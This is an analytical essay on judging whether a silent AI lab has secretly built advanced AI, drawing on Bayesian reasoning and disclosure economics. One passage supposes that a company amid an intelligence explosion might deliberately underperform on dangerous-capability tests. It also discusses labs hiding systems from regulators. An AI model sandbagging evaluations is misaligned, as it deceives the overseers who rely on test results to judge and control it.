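# Inferring the State of an AI Project from Its Silence: Secrecy, Disclosure and Claims of Advanced AI

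## How silence can count as evidence

Frontier developers are the companies and state projects that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They do most of this work in private and largely decide for themselves when to disclose what they have built. Investors, rivals, regulators and the public often have to judge the state of a project from very little information, and occasionally from none.

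What should an outsider believe about a well-funded laboratory that set out to build an AI more capable than people and has released no research, product or test scores for two years? The start-up Safe Superintelligence is close to this case. By late August 2026 it had raised 7 billion dollars for a product it had yet to unveil, as Globes reported in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). It had also gone two years without public research, according to *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

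At least four different situations would look like this from outside:

- The laboratory has built nothing.
- It has built something weaker than it hoped for, and would rather not show it.
- It has an advanced system and hides it.
- It has an advanced system and shows it only to a few people, such as investors, chosen customers or a government.

Showing a system to a few people first is ordinary practice. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", because the US government wanted time to assess what the model could do, and launched it for the public on July 9, 2026. OpenAI announced the preview, but if the company and its partners had kept quiet, the public would have seen nothing while the partners were already using the model. Silence is therefore always relative to an audience, and two honest observers can have different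 evidence about the same laboratory.

### What a laboratory can keep secret

A developer can try to hide four separate things: that a system exists, what it can do, how it was built, and its weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. A developer can hide some of these things while disclosing others. The developer of a typical commercial chatbot advertises its existence and abilities but keeps its weights and how it was built secret. Silence about those two things is therefore normal whether or not there has been a breakthrough, and an outsider learns little from it. Silence about a system's existence and abilities may be more informative.

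In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo (2025) argues that the public should know what the latest systems can do and that outside scientists should study them, while the weights stay out of the hands of terrorists. This policy only makes sense because a developer can reveal a capability without handing over the system that has it.

A developer can disclose a model without ever releasing it. *Disclosure* means telling outsiders that a system exists or what it can do. *Release* means letting outsiders use it, by offering it as a product, giving selected users access, or publishing the weights.

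A developer can also use a model that it neither discloses nor releases. *Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the organisation that built it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". The term is sometimes used more broadly, as it is here, to include use before release, whether or not outsiders also have access. Internal deployment may precede release or be permanent. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 six months before the public did, and Stix and colleagues think that some of the most capable future systems may only ever be used internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that under one US federal framework, regulators could request code, data and weights, but they would first have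 to know which company to investigate, and a purely internal system gives them no signal.

The last term, *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), is the hardest to define. Here it means an AI at least as good as skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Kokotajlo defines it as a system that matches the best humans at every cognitive task, skill and job. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult", and measures them with the kinds of test psychologists give people, on a scale where 100% is AGI.

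Whether a laboratory has AGI can depend on the definition used. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current generative systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, psychometric profile or the efficiency of learning new skills. It could not be judged under economic definitions without data on whether the systems replace workers. A laboratory could thus truthfully announce AGI under one definition while having nothing to announce under another. Anyone estimating the probability that a laboratory has AGI has to choose a definition first and keep to it as evidence comes in.

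### Bayes' rule and missing evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence. Write H for the hypothesis that the laboratory has an advanced system, and S for silence. In words: the probability of H after the silence equals its probability before, multiplied by how likely silence would be if H were true, and divided by how likely silence was overall. In symbols:

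P(H | S) = P(S | H) × P(H) / P(S)

The bar reads "given". P(H) is the *prior*, the probability before counting the evidence in question, and P(H | S) is the *posterior*, the probability afterwards. The overall chance of silence is an average over the two possibilities, each weighted by its prior:

P(S) = P(S | H) × P(H) + P(S | not H) × P(not H)

In *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023) write an equivalent version of the rule in odds, which is often easier to do in one's head. The odds on H after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by P(S | H) / P(S | not H). This fraction, the *likelihood ratio*, measures how much more probable the evidence is if H is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 favours H, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

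Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, shows that the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is usually wrong as a claim about probabilities. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, used the saying in 2002 about weapons inspectors who had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. To see why it is usually wrong, let E be some public sign of the system, such as a demonstration, so that S is the absence of E.

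1. Divide both sides of Bayes' rule by P(H). The result is P(H | S) / P(H) = P(S | H) / P(S), so silence lowers the probability of H exactly when P(S | H) is smaller than P(S).
2. P(S) is a weighted average of P(S | H) and P(S | not H). It is therefore larger than P(S | H) exactly when P(S | not H) is larger than P(S | H).
3. Silence and a public sign exclude each other, and one of them must occur, so P(S | H) = 1 − P(E | H), and likewise for not H. The condition in step 2 then amounts to P(E | H) being larger than P(E | not H).

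The absence of evidence lowers the probability of a hypothesis exactly when that evidence would be more likely if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. The proof assumes only that the prior is neither 0 nor 1 and that somebody looked for the evidence. A person who never reads AI news learns nothing about the laboratory from not having heard of a demonstration, because they wouldn't have heard of one either way.

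Stephens notes that the theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size, which is what people disagree about.

### A worked example

Suppose an outsider gives the laboratory a 10% chance of having an advanced system. If it has one, the chance that it would have stayed silent this long is 50%. If it doesn't, the chance is 95%, because a few laboratories without one would still publish something, such as a minor paper or a boast. These numbers are illustrative.

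It helps to picture a thousand such laboratories. A hundred have the system, and 50 of those are silent. Nine hundred lack it, and 855 of those are silent. Of the 905 silent laboratories, 50 have the system:

0.50 × 0.10 / (0.50 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.05 / 0.905 ≈ 5.5%

Two years of silence have cut the probability nearly in half, which is evidence but far from a refutation. If the laboratory had broken its silence, the same assumptions would give a probability of 0.05 / 0.095, or about 53%. Silence typically moves the estimate much less than a public sign does, because silence is common under both hypotheses, while a public sign is rare unless there is something to show.

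The prior must equal the average of the probabilities the outsider would assign after silence and after a sign, weighted by how likely each is. Here, 0.905 × 5.5% plus 0.095 × 53% gives the prior of 10%. If a demonstration would raise the probability that the laboratory has succeeded, silence must therefore lower it. An outsider cannot consistently argue that a demonstration would prove success and that the lack of one proves the laboratory has succeeded so thoroughly that it must hide.

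Silence does raise the probability of the narrower hypothesis that the laboratory has succeeded and is saying nothing. In the example, that probability starts at 5% (half of the 10%) and rises to 5.5%. Silence rules out the other half, in which the laboratory had succeeded and told everyone. Someone who reports that the evidence "fits" a secret success is therefore right, but the increase is only half a percentage point.

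### Laboratories that never publish

Now change one thing. The laboratory announced when it was founded that it would publish nothing until it had finished, and it has kept to that. Put the chance of silence at 98% if it has an advanced system and 100% if it has none:

0.98 × 0.10 / (0.98 × 0.10 + 1.00 × 0.90) = 0.098 / 0.998 ≈ 9.8%

The estimate has barely moved from 10%. Stephens gives the example of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin. A lack of tracks is normally evidence that no bear has come by, but not for someone who shares the cabin with a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks, because the snow would be smooth either way. A policy of publishing nothing has the same effect, so an outsider who knows about the policy has to account for it before inferring anything from the silence.

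Such a laboratory's silence is not evidence of success either, and the 9.8% is only as reliable as the 10% it started from. The timing of the policy also matters. A rule adopted at the founding, before there was anything to hide, has no connection with later success. If a laboratory published freely for years and then stopped, a breakthrough is one possible reason, but so are a lawsuit, a new competitor and a run of bad results. Stopping is evidence of success only if success makes it more likely than those alternatives do.

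### What the laboratory wants outsiders to think

Young and colleagues partly explain where figures like 50% and 95% could come from, at least for people who decline to answer a question. In their model, a silent source is often weighing what it would like others to believe against a need to be accurate. If the source wants to say yes, knows the answer, and would face consequences for lying, its silence suggests that the answer is no. They tested this on 325 British participants, who read dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about whether a tax reform had worked. The dialogues varied whether the politician would have wanted to say yes, how much the politician was likely to know, and whether the question came in the street or in a parliament where lying was illegal. The model's predictions accounted for 98% of the variation in average answers across the eight versions. The study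 concerns how people reason, not AI companies, but the three factors carry over fairly well.

A laboratory that is raising money would like investors to think it has succeeded. If false claims have serious consequences, failed laboratories should mostly stay silent, and the 95% in the example is reasonable. If there are no consequences, many failed laboratories will claim success, and silence becomes less typical of failure. Lowering the 95% to 60% raises the posterior probability that a silent laboratory has succeeded from 5.5% to about 8.5%.

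Silence can even be evidence that a laboratory has succeeded. Suppose a laboratory wants the world to think it has nothing, because it fears regulators or thieves, but its leaders will not tell an outright lie. When a journalist asks whether it has AGI, it can truthfully say no if it doesn't, but must avoid denying it if it does. If it would decline to comment 90% of the time if it had AGI and 40% of the time if it didn't, a refusal raises a 10% prior to 20%. The laboratory can prevent this inference by refusing all such questions from its first day, whatever the true answer, which brings the likelihood ratio back to 1. Until it does, outsiders should count a failure to deny separately from a failure to publish.

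### How long the silence has lasted

In almost every real case, the strength of silence as evidence also depends on how long ago the supposed system was finished. A developer is much more likely to have said nothing about an advanced system finished last month than about one finished two years ago. In 2025, Kokotajlo guessed that three to nine months typically pass between a frontier capability first existing and the developer announcing it. The gap for GPT-4 was six months, which is within that range.

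We can split the 10% prior evenly between a system finished in the last six months and an older one. If the recent system has a 95% chance of still being hidden and the older one has a 5% chance, the average is still 50% and the total posterior is still 5.5%. But the probability of an older system drops from 5% to about 0.3%, while the probability of a recent one rises slightly, from 5% to 5.2%. On these numbers, two years of silence is strong evidence that the laboratory did not succeed more than six months ago, but it is no evidence against a more recent success.

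### Three positions

There are three broad positions on how to interpret a developer's silence and claims. The first is that a finished advanced AI would soon become visible, because its owner would have much to gain from showing it and would find it hard to conceal. In a version of this argument from economics, called *unravelling*, those with good news disclose it one after another until only those with the worst news stay silent. Kokotajlo takes the second position, that the existence of AGI would by default be "a closely guarded secret for some months", known to a few teams and the leadership. The third is that an unsupported claim to have AGI deserves almost no credit. Most commenters took this view in the 2012 forum thread *What probability would you give to FinalState's assertion*, where estimates for one lone programmer's claim ranged from 2% down to roughly one in ten million.

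On what silence is worth, these positions differ mainly over a single number, the chance of silence given success. With the 10% prior and the 95% chance of silence from a laboratory without an advanced system, that number does the following:

| Chance of silence if the laboratory has the system | Probability that it has the system, after silence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 90% | 9.5% |

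Someone who expects success to show will conclude that a quiet laboratory has almost certainly failed, while someone who expects secrecy will barely change their estimate. A sceptic about claims can accept any row, since a tiny prior stays tiny in all of them. No row gives an estimate above 10%. Silence would raise the estimate only if successful laboratories were quieter than failed ones, so anyone who thinks that a silent laboratory *probably* has AGI must be relying on a high prior or other evidence.

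## The case that a finished advanced AI would become visible

Anyone who thinks a finished advanced AI would soon become visible has to defend a low probability, such as 5%, that a developer who succeeded would stay silent. One way is to add up what the developer would give up by keeping quiet. Economists also have an argument that doesn't depend on the details of the AI business. If buyers treat silence as bad news, every seller whose product is better than the worst has a reason to disclose its quality.

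### What a developer gives up by staying quiet

The need to raise money is probably the strongest part of the commercial case. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum post, considers whether a company could hide an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that capabilities rise very fast. The post gives a rough cost estimate of 70 million to 2 trillion dollars, with 10 to 100 billion as its main scenario. For comparison, it lists some of the larger privately funded projects, including the Gorgon liquefied gas project, which cost 54 billion dollars, and the Channel Tunnel, which cost 21 billion at current values. A secret project in the post's range could therefore be among the biggest private investments in history, and its backers would have to commit without the growth in users and revenue that investors usually want to see. As the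 post puts it, "It's hard to have 100M users if your product is a secret." OpenAI raised 40 billion dollars in March 2025, but it could show investors a hugely popular app.

Safe Superintelligence complicates this argument because it had raised a total of 7 billion dollars by late August 2026, according to Globes, without unveiling a product. But that is less than the bottom of the post's main range, and AI companies have to keep raising capital. Investors who backed a company on a promise may want to see results before they invest more.

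The post also argues that a successful public product makes hiring much easier. Skilled researchers can earn a decent salary in many places, so the status of working on something well known matters a lot to them, and people are more likely to look at job openings at a company they have heard of. Customers might also help with training. If a developer needs data from real use to build its most powerful models, it has to release an up-to-date model widely, and hiding the current model would slow down the next one. It's unclear how strong this argument is, because customers of an older model also produce data.

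Competition also gives a developer a reason to release its system early. Suppose that only one developer has some capability, and that each month there is a 15% chance that a rival catches up. The chance that the developer is still alone after six months is 0.85 to the sixth power, or about 38%. If it hid its system for those six months, it would probably have lost the chance to be first and to charge the prices that a sole seller can. The 15% is made up, but any steady chance of a rival catching up makes a secret lead less valuable the longer the developer waits.

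A commenter on the post expected strong competition to lower the value of each extra bit of intelligence, because cheap models can do much of the work that expensive ones do. The commenter had also heard Chinese strategy described as staying one or two steps behind the frontier, since copying is far cheaper. If sudden large gains were possible, the commenter expected the largest developers to make them, rather than an isolated group that nobody was watching. This supports the case for visibility, because the largest developers tend to have the most customers and investors to satisfy.

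The claim about cheap models is less one-sided, because if a slightly better model earns little extra, a developer loses little by hiding it. The commercial argument is strongest for a system far better than anything on sale. A finished AGI would presumably be such a system, unless rivals were close to building one themselves.

The same commenter thought that abstract arguments about secrecy settle little, but that "the empirical evidence is quite positive so far, against secrecy". This partly matches the post's claim that AI companies rarely have internal models much better than their public ones. The record is real evidence, but it comes from developers with products to sell and from systems short of AGI, and the commenter accepted that things could change quickly if circumstances did. It also leaves out any system that a developer never revealed. It is therefore better evidence of how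 long developers usually delay (six months for GPT-4) than of whether anybody has kept a system secret for good.

None of these pressures forces a developer to show its best system. The post suggests that a company could keep selling weaker models, which are cheaper to run and need less protection. It could also give limited access to firms in a field such as quantitative finance, where intellectual work pays extremely well per person, or compete in that field itself. A company with a strong secret model could probably also use it to build small public models that keep up with its rivals' products. For these reasons the post calls the objections to a secret intelligence explosion reasonable but not "damning", and rates such an explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible". That seems about right for the commercial argument taken alone, since staying silent would cost a developer money but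 it might accept the loss.

### Unravelling

The economic version started from the question of whether laws need to force sellers to disclose the quality of their goods if lying is already illegal. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, answered it using the example of a box of apples. Buyers can tell from the box's size that it holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet or be vague, but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they should conclude the box is empty.

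Suppose there are three equally common kinds of AI developer, whose best models would score 20, 60 and 100 on a capability test. Investors value each developer at the score they expect it to have. A developer can publish its true score or say nothing.

1. Suppose that everyone stays silent. Investors can't tell the developers apart, so they value each at the average of 20, 60 and 100, which is 60. A developer with a score of 100 gains 40 by publishing, and does so.
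2. Investors now know that a silent developer has 20 or 60, and value it at 40. A developer with a score of 60 gains 20 by publishing, and does so.
3. Only developers with a score of 20 are still silent. Investors value them at 20, and publishing would gain them nothing.

This process is called unravelling. Investors and developers can work out where it leads without going through the steps in real time. In the end, only a developer with the worst score stays silent, so the chance of silence from a developer with a score of 100 is zero.

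Milgrom (1981) proved a general version in *Good News and Bad News*. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal any of them, but can't misreport them. A buyer then decides how much to buy. The proof, somewhat simplified, goes as follows. Let x be what the salesman knows, v(x) the value the buyer would put on the product after seeing all of x, and w(x) the value the buyer puts on it after the salesman's actual report.

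1. The salesman always has the option of revealing everything, so he never settles for a report that leaves him worse off. Hence w(x) ≥ v(x) for every x.
2. The buyer knows how the salesman chooses his reports, so the buyer's valuations are right on average. Hence the average of w(x) over all the possible x equals the average of v(x).
3. If w(x) were above v(x) for some x that had a real chance of occurring, the average of w would be above the average of v, which contradicts step 2. Hence w(x) = v(x), and the salesman gains nothing by concealing.

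The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is as bad as it could be, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism." For the proof, Milgrom requires the buyer to act on any report that bears on the purchase. This rules out an odd outcome in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman therefore makes only useless ones.

He also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst of those reported. AI developers choose which test results to put in an announcement, and a reader could sensibly assume the same about the missing results.

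The formal argument doesn't depend on competition, so a weakness in the commercial point about rivals wouldn't undermine it. Grossman thought it fairly obvious that good sellers in a competitive market would set themselves apart from bad ones, but found it remarkable that a monopolist would do so too. Even a developer years ahead of everyone else would have to publish or let investors assume the worst.

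The result does depend on some conditions:

- Disclosure is free, and the audience can check it.
- Everyone knows that the developer has a result to report.
- The audience is sceptical about silence.
- The developer wants to look strong.

Each of them can fail for an AI developer, though the failures don't all help a *successful* developer to stay hidden.

### If disclosure is costly or hard to check

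Suppose that publishing a score lowers the developer's value by 45, perhaps because competitors learn something useful from it. A developer with a score of 100 is then worth 55 if it publishes. If investors value silent developers at 60, it does better by staying silent. Developers with lower scores have even less reason to publish, so everyone stays silent. The average score of the silent developers is then 60, which matches the investors' valuation, and investors can infer nothing from a developer's silence.

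In a 1983 model by the economist Robert Verrecchia, a manager discloses news only when it is good enough to justify the cost of disclosure, so a silent manager may have any news below that threshold. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) mentions the expense of having a claim verified and the possible reactions of regulators, consumers and competitors as examples of such costs.

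They also show that a cost does not guarantee silence, contrary to what accounting researchers often write. The example with a cost of 45 has a second stable outcome. Suppose investors expect any developer with a score of 100 to publish, and so value silent developers at 40. A developer with a score of 100 then publishes, because publishing leaves it with 55 and silence would leave it with 40. The others stay silent, and their average score is indeed 40. In this example, whether the best developers publish depends on what investors expect.

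To choose between such outcomes, Bertomeu and colleagues use a rule that picks the one in which silence is worth most. Roughly, the reason is that a silent manager can offer investors an explanation of the silence that they would be rational to believe. Applying their rule to the three scores gives this:

| Cost of publishing | Who publishes | Value of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | Developers with 60 or 100 | 20 |
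| Between 20 and 40 | Only developers with 100 | 40 |
| Above 40 | Nobody | 60 |

Unravelling survives small costs in this example because the scores are far apart. When the differences between neighbouring cases keep shrinking, any cost can stop the process at some point. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models such a case, where the hidden fact is the age of someone's information. As information gets older, each further step in age makes less difference to its value, so holders of fresh information pay to certify it while holders of stale information keep quiet.

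A very bad worst case has the opposite effect. Suppose the weakest developers are worth −100 to an investor instead of 20, for example because of debts or lawsuits that investors would have to cover. The average over all three kinds is then 20. Even if publishing costs 45, developers worth 100 prefer to publish. Once they have, those worth 60 do too, because they would rather keep 15 than be grouped with companies worth −100. Bertomeu and colleagues find that, in general, unravelling can still occur when publishing has a substantial cost, provided disastrous outcomes are common enough.

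A developer's choice to reveal a finished AGI depends mostly on how the cost of publishing compares with the size of the success. If the top score is 1,000 instead of 100 and the cost stays at 45, the average over the three kinds rises to 360, but a developer with the top score keeps 955 if it publishes. It would prefer to hide only if the cost were above 640. A fixed cost that makes a developer hide a modest lead is therefore unlikely to make it hide an enormous one. The argument that developers would hide AGI depends on costs that grow with the capability. Possible examples are theft by a foreign state and seizure by the developer's own government. Whether these are large enough is one of the main disagreements between the case for visibility and the case for secrecy.

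Zhu notes in lecture slides on Verrecchia's paper that the competitive cost of disclosure may also fall over time, which lowers the threshold for disclosing. If the cost in the table drops from 45 to 30 and later to 10, the developers with 100 publish first and those with 60 follow, so unravelling still happens, but late. That fits the habit of announcing a model some months after staff start using it, though there are other explanations for the delay, such as safety testing.

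If the audience can't check a disclosure, a developer with a score of 20 can claim 100 as easily as one that scored 100. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's boast of being "the best ulcer doctor in the world". He treats a seller who won't guarantee a checkable statement as having said nothing. An announcement of AGI without evidence is closer to the doctor's boast, especially since people disagree about what would count as AGI. A successful developer might therefore talk a great deal about its system without outsiders being able to tell that it had succeeded.

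When a quality is hard to verify, Grossman's remedy is for the seller to offer a warranty on something easier to observe. A buyer may not be able to judge how well a car is built but can tell when it breaks down, and a seller who offers less than full cover gives buyers reason to suspect that the car is bad. An AI developer could similarly charge only for work that its system completes, which would cost a developer with a weak system far more than one with a strong system.

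### If nobody knows whether there is anything to report

In Milgrom's proof, the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom recognised that this is a strong assumption and suggested studying a salesman whose amount of information the buyer can't verify. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, took up the related question of why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing what the company will earn. One answer in the literature that grew from the paper is that investors don't know whether the manager has the information. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a common theme of such models is that unravelling fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and its holder can't prove that there is no more.

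Suppose disclosure is free again, but half of all developers have no score yet, perhaps because their model is still in training. These developers are worth 60 on average. The other half are split evenly between scores of 20, 60 and 100. Developers with 100 publish, as before, and so do those with 60. Those with 20 stay silent, as do the developers with nothing to report, who outnumber them three to one. The average value of a silent developer is then (3 × 60 + 1 × 20) / 4 = 50, so by staying silent the weakest developers are valued at 50 instead of 20.

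This uncertainty lets a developer hide a poor result by staying silent. A developer with a score of 100 still publishes, because 100 is more than 50. An outsider can no longer infer that a silent laboratory has the worst possible result, but can still infer that it doesn't have a finished system of the best kind. Commentators are right that a quiet laboratory "may just not be done yet", but this doesn't support the idea that it has secretly succeeded.

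The result changes if costs vary from one developer to another and outsiders can't see them. Bertomeu and colleagues show that Verrecchia's fixed cost and Dye's uncertain information are both special cases of a cost that only the manager knows. A developer with no information behaves like one with an infinite cost. Suppose instead that every developer has a score, but half of them, regardless of score, face a cost of 90 while the other half can publish for free. The high-cost developers with scores of 20, 60 and 100 all stay silent, as do the low-cost developers with 20. These four groups are equal in size, so the average score of the silent developers is (20 + 60 + 100 + 20) / 4 = 50.

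So silence is worth 50 in both cases, but here a quarter of the silent developers have a score of 100 and know it. Before anyone decided whether to publish, the share was a third, so silence is still mild evidence against success. An outsider can't tell from the valuation alone which of the two situations applies.

Some evidence suggests that real companies face hidden, varying disclosure costs. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to earnings forecasts that managers chose to publish. Many of these forecasts contained bad news, which should not happen if every manager faces the same fixed cost and speaks only when the news is good enough. In the best fit, the cost was high on average and varied widely. Earnings forecasts are very different from announcements of AGI, but the result is a reason to distrust any simple rule that silence means failure.

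### If the audience is too trusting

Unravelling also assumes that people draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple two-player laboratory game. The sender held private information and chose whether to disclose it, and the receiver then acted on what the sender had or hadn't shown. Theory predicts that senders will reveal nearly everything.

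The senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling started but stopped partway. The experimenters also asked both sides what they believed, and found that many receivers were not sceptical enough about senders who had disclosed nothing. Senders withheld bad news because they expected this to work. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and on average those expectations were accurate.

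Suppose the example used a finer scale, with possible scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, all equally common, and that trusting investors value a silent developer at 50. Developers who score 60 or more publish, while those who score 20 or 40 stay silent. The silent developers average 30, so investors overrate them by 20 points on average. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the experiment.

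As with missing information, silence benefits those with poor results. Those with the best results gain from speaking even if the audience is a little gullible. A developer with AGI would stay quiet on these grounds only if the audience valued a silent developer almost as highly as one that had proved it had AGI, which is hard to imagine outside a speculative boom.

Jin and colleagues found that people were not sceptical enough of silence when they had no repeated feedback, which makes the result more worrying for AI. Investors get regular feedback about start-ups because most of them eventually succeed or fail in public, but nobody has had repeated feedback about which silent laboratories turned out to have a finished AGI. If people need such feedback to become properly sceptical, they will have to judge the most important case without it.

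### If the developer wants to look weak

Instead of wanting a high valuation, a developer might want outsiders to underestimate it because it fears regulators, thieves or a rival's response. The process then runs in reverse. With the same three scores and free, checkable disclosure, outsiders estimate each developer's score at 60 when everyone is silent. Developers with 20 publish to look weaker. Outsiders then raise their estimate for the silent ones to 80, so developers with 60 publish too. Only developers with 100 stay silent, and outsiders can infer their score from that.

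This reverse unravelling would probably break down, because weakness is much harder to prove than strength. Solving a difficult problem under fair conditions shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may have failed on purpose, or its developer may have tested an older version. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out that a company in the middle of an intelligence explosion might deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, or not run them. A developer whose model could score 100 can therefore publish a convincing 20, and outsiders learn little from low scores or from silence. The argument depends much more on Milgrom's assumption that the audience can detect concealment here than it does when sellers are trying to impress.

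Most AI companies probably want investors to think they are strong, and some rivals and officials to think they are less strong. A company can try to achieve both by showing its results to investors in confidence. Unravelling may then happen in private, with investors as sceptical as Milgrom's argument requires, while the public sees nothing. In that case, public silence is much weaker evidence, and the price those investors paid is more informative.

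### Which developers the argument covers

The case for visibility is strong for a company that depends on selling AI and raising money. Such a company has to persuade customers and investors repeatedly, it can usually prove what its models do, and the value of a success on the scale of AGI would far outweigh the ordinary drawbacks of disclosure. It seems defensible to estimate a 5% or 10% chance that the company would still be silent two years after finishing, but that estimate would be far too low for two months after finishing.

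The case is weak for a developer that benefits from secrecy and can fund itself. A state project does not need to win customers, and its government may value secrecy more than a high valuation. A company with large profits from another business could also keep its system secret for a while. How much the developer stands to gain or lose matters more here than its legal form. A private company that expects the government to take over its system might have as much reason to hide it as an army would.

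A company that builds in public could also become secretive when it succeeds. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists founders' preferences, hiring and fundraising as the reasons AI companies build in public today. Founders who have enjoyed shipping products may change their minds once the stakes are higher. A company that can hand more of its work to AI systems has less need to attract recruits. The post leaves open whether fundraising would still require publicity, since governments can finance projects of this size and weaker models can bring in revenue. Anyone who infers failure from a company's silence should therefore consider how long it could keep its computers running without a new investor.

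## The case that it could be hidden, and probably would be for a time

A developer that stays silent gives up money, so secrecy is likely only if its leaders fear disclosure more than losing that money. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that they would in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He expects AGI to be secret at first because new capabilities usually are, for three to nine months by his guess. He predicts that the project's leaders would then try to keep it secret for longer, while using it to automate their research and build stronger systems.

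Some delay before a new model's release is ordinary, and only the extra delay depends on leaders wanting to hide something. The America First Policy Institute's policy paper *Under the Radar* (2026) explains that staff spend weeks preparing a new model for the public. They have to make it refuse harmful requests, build the infrastructure to run it cheaply and improve it on important tasks.

We can use Kokotajlo's guess to estimate how likely a laboratory is to be silent if it has succeeded. Suppose the usual delay before disclosure is equally likely to be any length between three and nine months. A system finished six months ago then has a 50% chance of still being secret, and one finished a year ago has no chance. If leaders wait twice as long with AGI, the delay is six to eighteen months, and a year-old system has a 50% chance of still being secret. The public would know about a two-year-old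 system in either case. The even spread and the doubling are assumptions, but Kokotajlo himself speaks only of "some months", so his argument gives little support to the idea that a quiet laboratory has had AGI for years.

### What leaders would be afraid of

Kokotajlo lists several fears: a public backlash and general chaos, competitors racing harder to catch up, and enemies at home or abroad who might stop or slow the project. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* adds that a company might worry about panic over job losses, or about its government nationalising it.

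In June 2026, developers got some reason to worry about restrictions. According to the America First Policy Institute, the US Commerce Department learned that users could get around the safeguards on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the AI company Anthropic's most powerful public models. On June 12 the department barred Anthropic from giving any foreigner access to them, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users, and the department began to ease the controls two weeks later. Some reports suggest that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June and faced no controls. A leaked text of the order reportedly named only the two models that officials knew about.

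The officials acted because outsiders could misuse models they already had access to. Describing a new model without releasing it would not have created that problem, so the episode gives developers more reason to withhold a new model than to keep its existence secret. A developer could still conclude from the episode that the government restricts what it can see.

In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in September 2025, Kokotajlo called it "quite plausible" that China would steal a leading American model's weights. A state that did so could close most of the gap at once if it had enough computing power to run the model. Secrecy might make theft less likely by giving thieves less reason to look, but it wouldn't make the weights harder to copy. Kokotajlo also expects the Chinese government to find out about an AGI project anyway.

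If he is right about that, secrecy offers little protection against the most capable thief. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* gives this as a reason governments might not push so hard for secrecy. Kokotajlo answers that project leaders and officials are likely to exaggerate what openness would reveal to foreign adversaries. For predicting whether they will hide a system, it's enough that they believe secrecy works.

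Kokotajlo now thinks that competitors will race about as hard as they can whether or not anyone announces AGI, but he still expects leaders to fear that an announcement would spur their rivals on.

The developer's government might want a project hidden because military projects usually are, or the company might hide its progress from the government to avoid losing control. Kokotajlo expects the company to tell the White House, because a president who first heard about the project from a worried employee might shut it down, while one who already supported it would probably defend it. If the company did tell the White House, some officials would know about the project, but the public and most of Congress would not. An outsider could then look for signs in how the government behaves, such as unusual protection for one company. There would be no such signs if the company hid the project from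 the government too.

### When research becomes the best use of the system

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* gives an economic reason to expect secrecy, in addition to fear. It argues that AI companies sell their best models today because they have no better use for them, but once a model can do the work of AI researchers, its owner may gain more by using it to build the next model. Stix and colleagues describe the result as a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the leading company extends its lead by automating its scarcest and most valuable labour and has a growing incentive to cut back what it offers outsiders.

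Many people in the field find this convincing. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, such as that it would vary by company.

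The most common reason, given in 12 interviews, was competitive advantage, since selling the model would speed up rivals too. In 10 interviews, researchers pointed out that computing power is scarce and that chips serving customers can't be used for research. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. Six mentioned security or the spread of capabilities. This concern includes *distillation*, in which a competitor trains its own model on a better model's answers.

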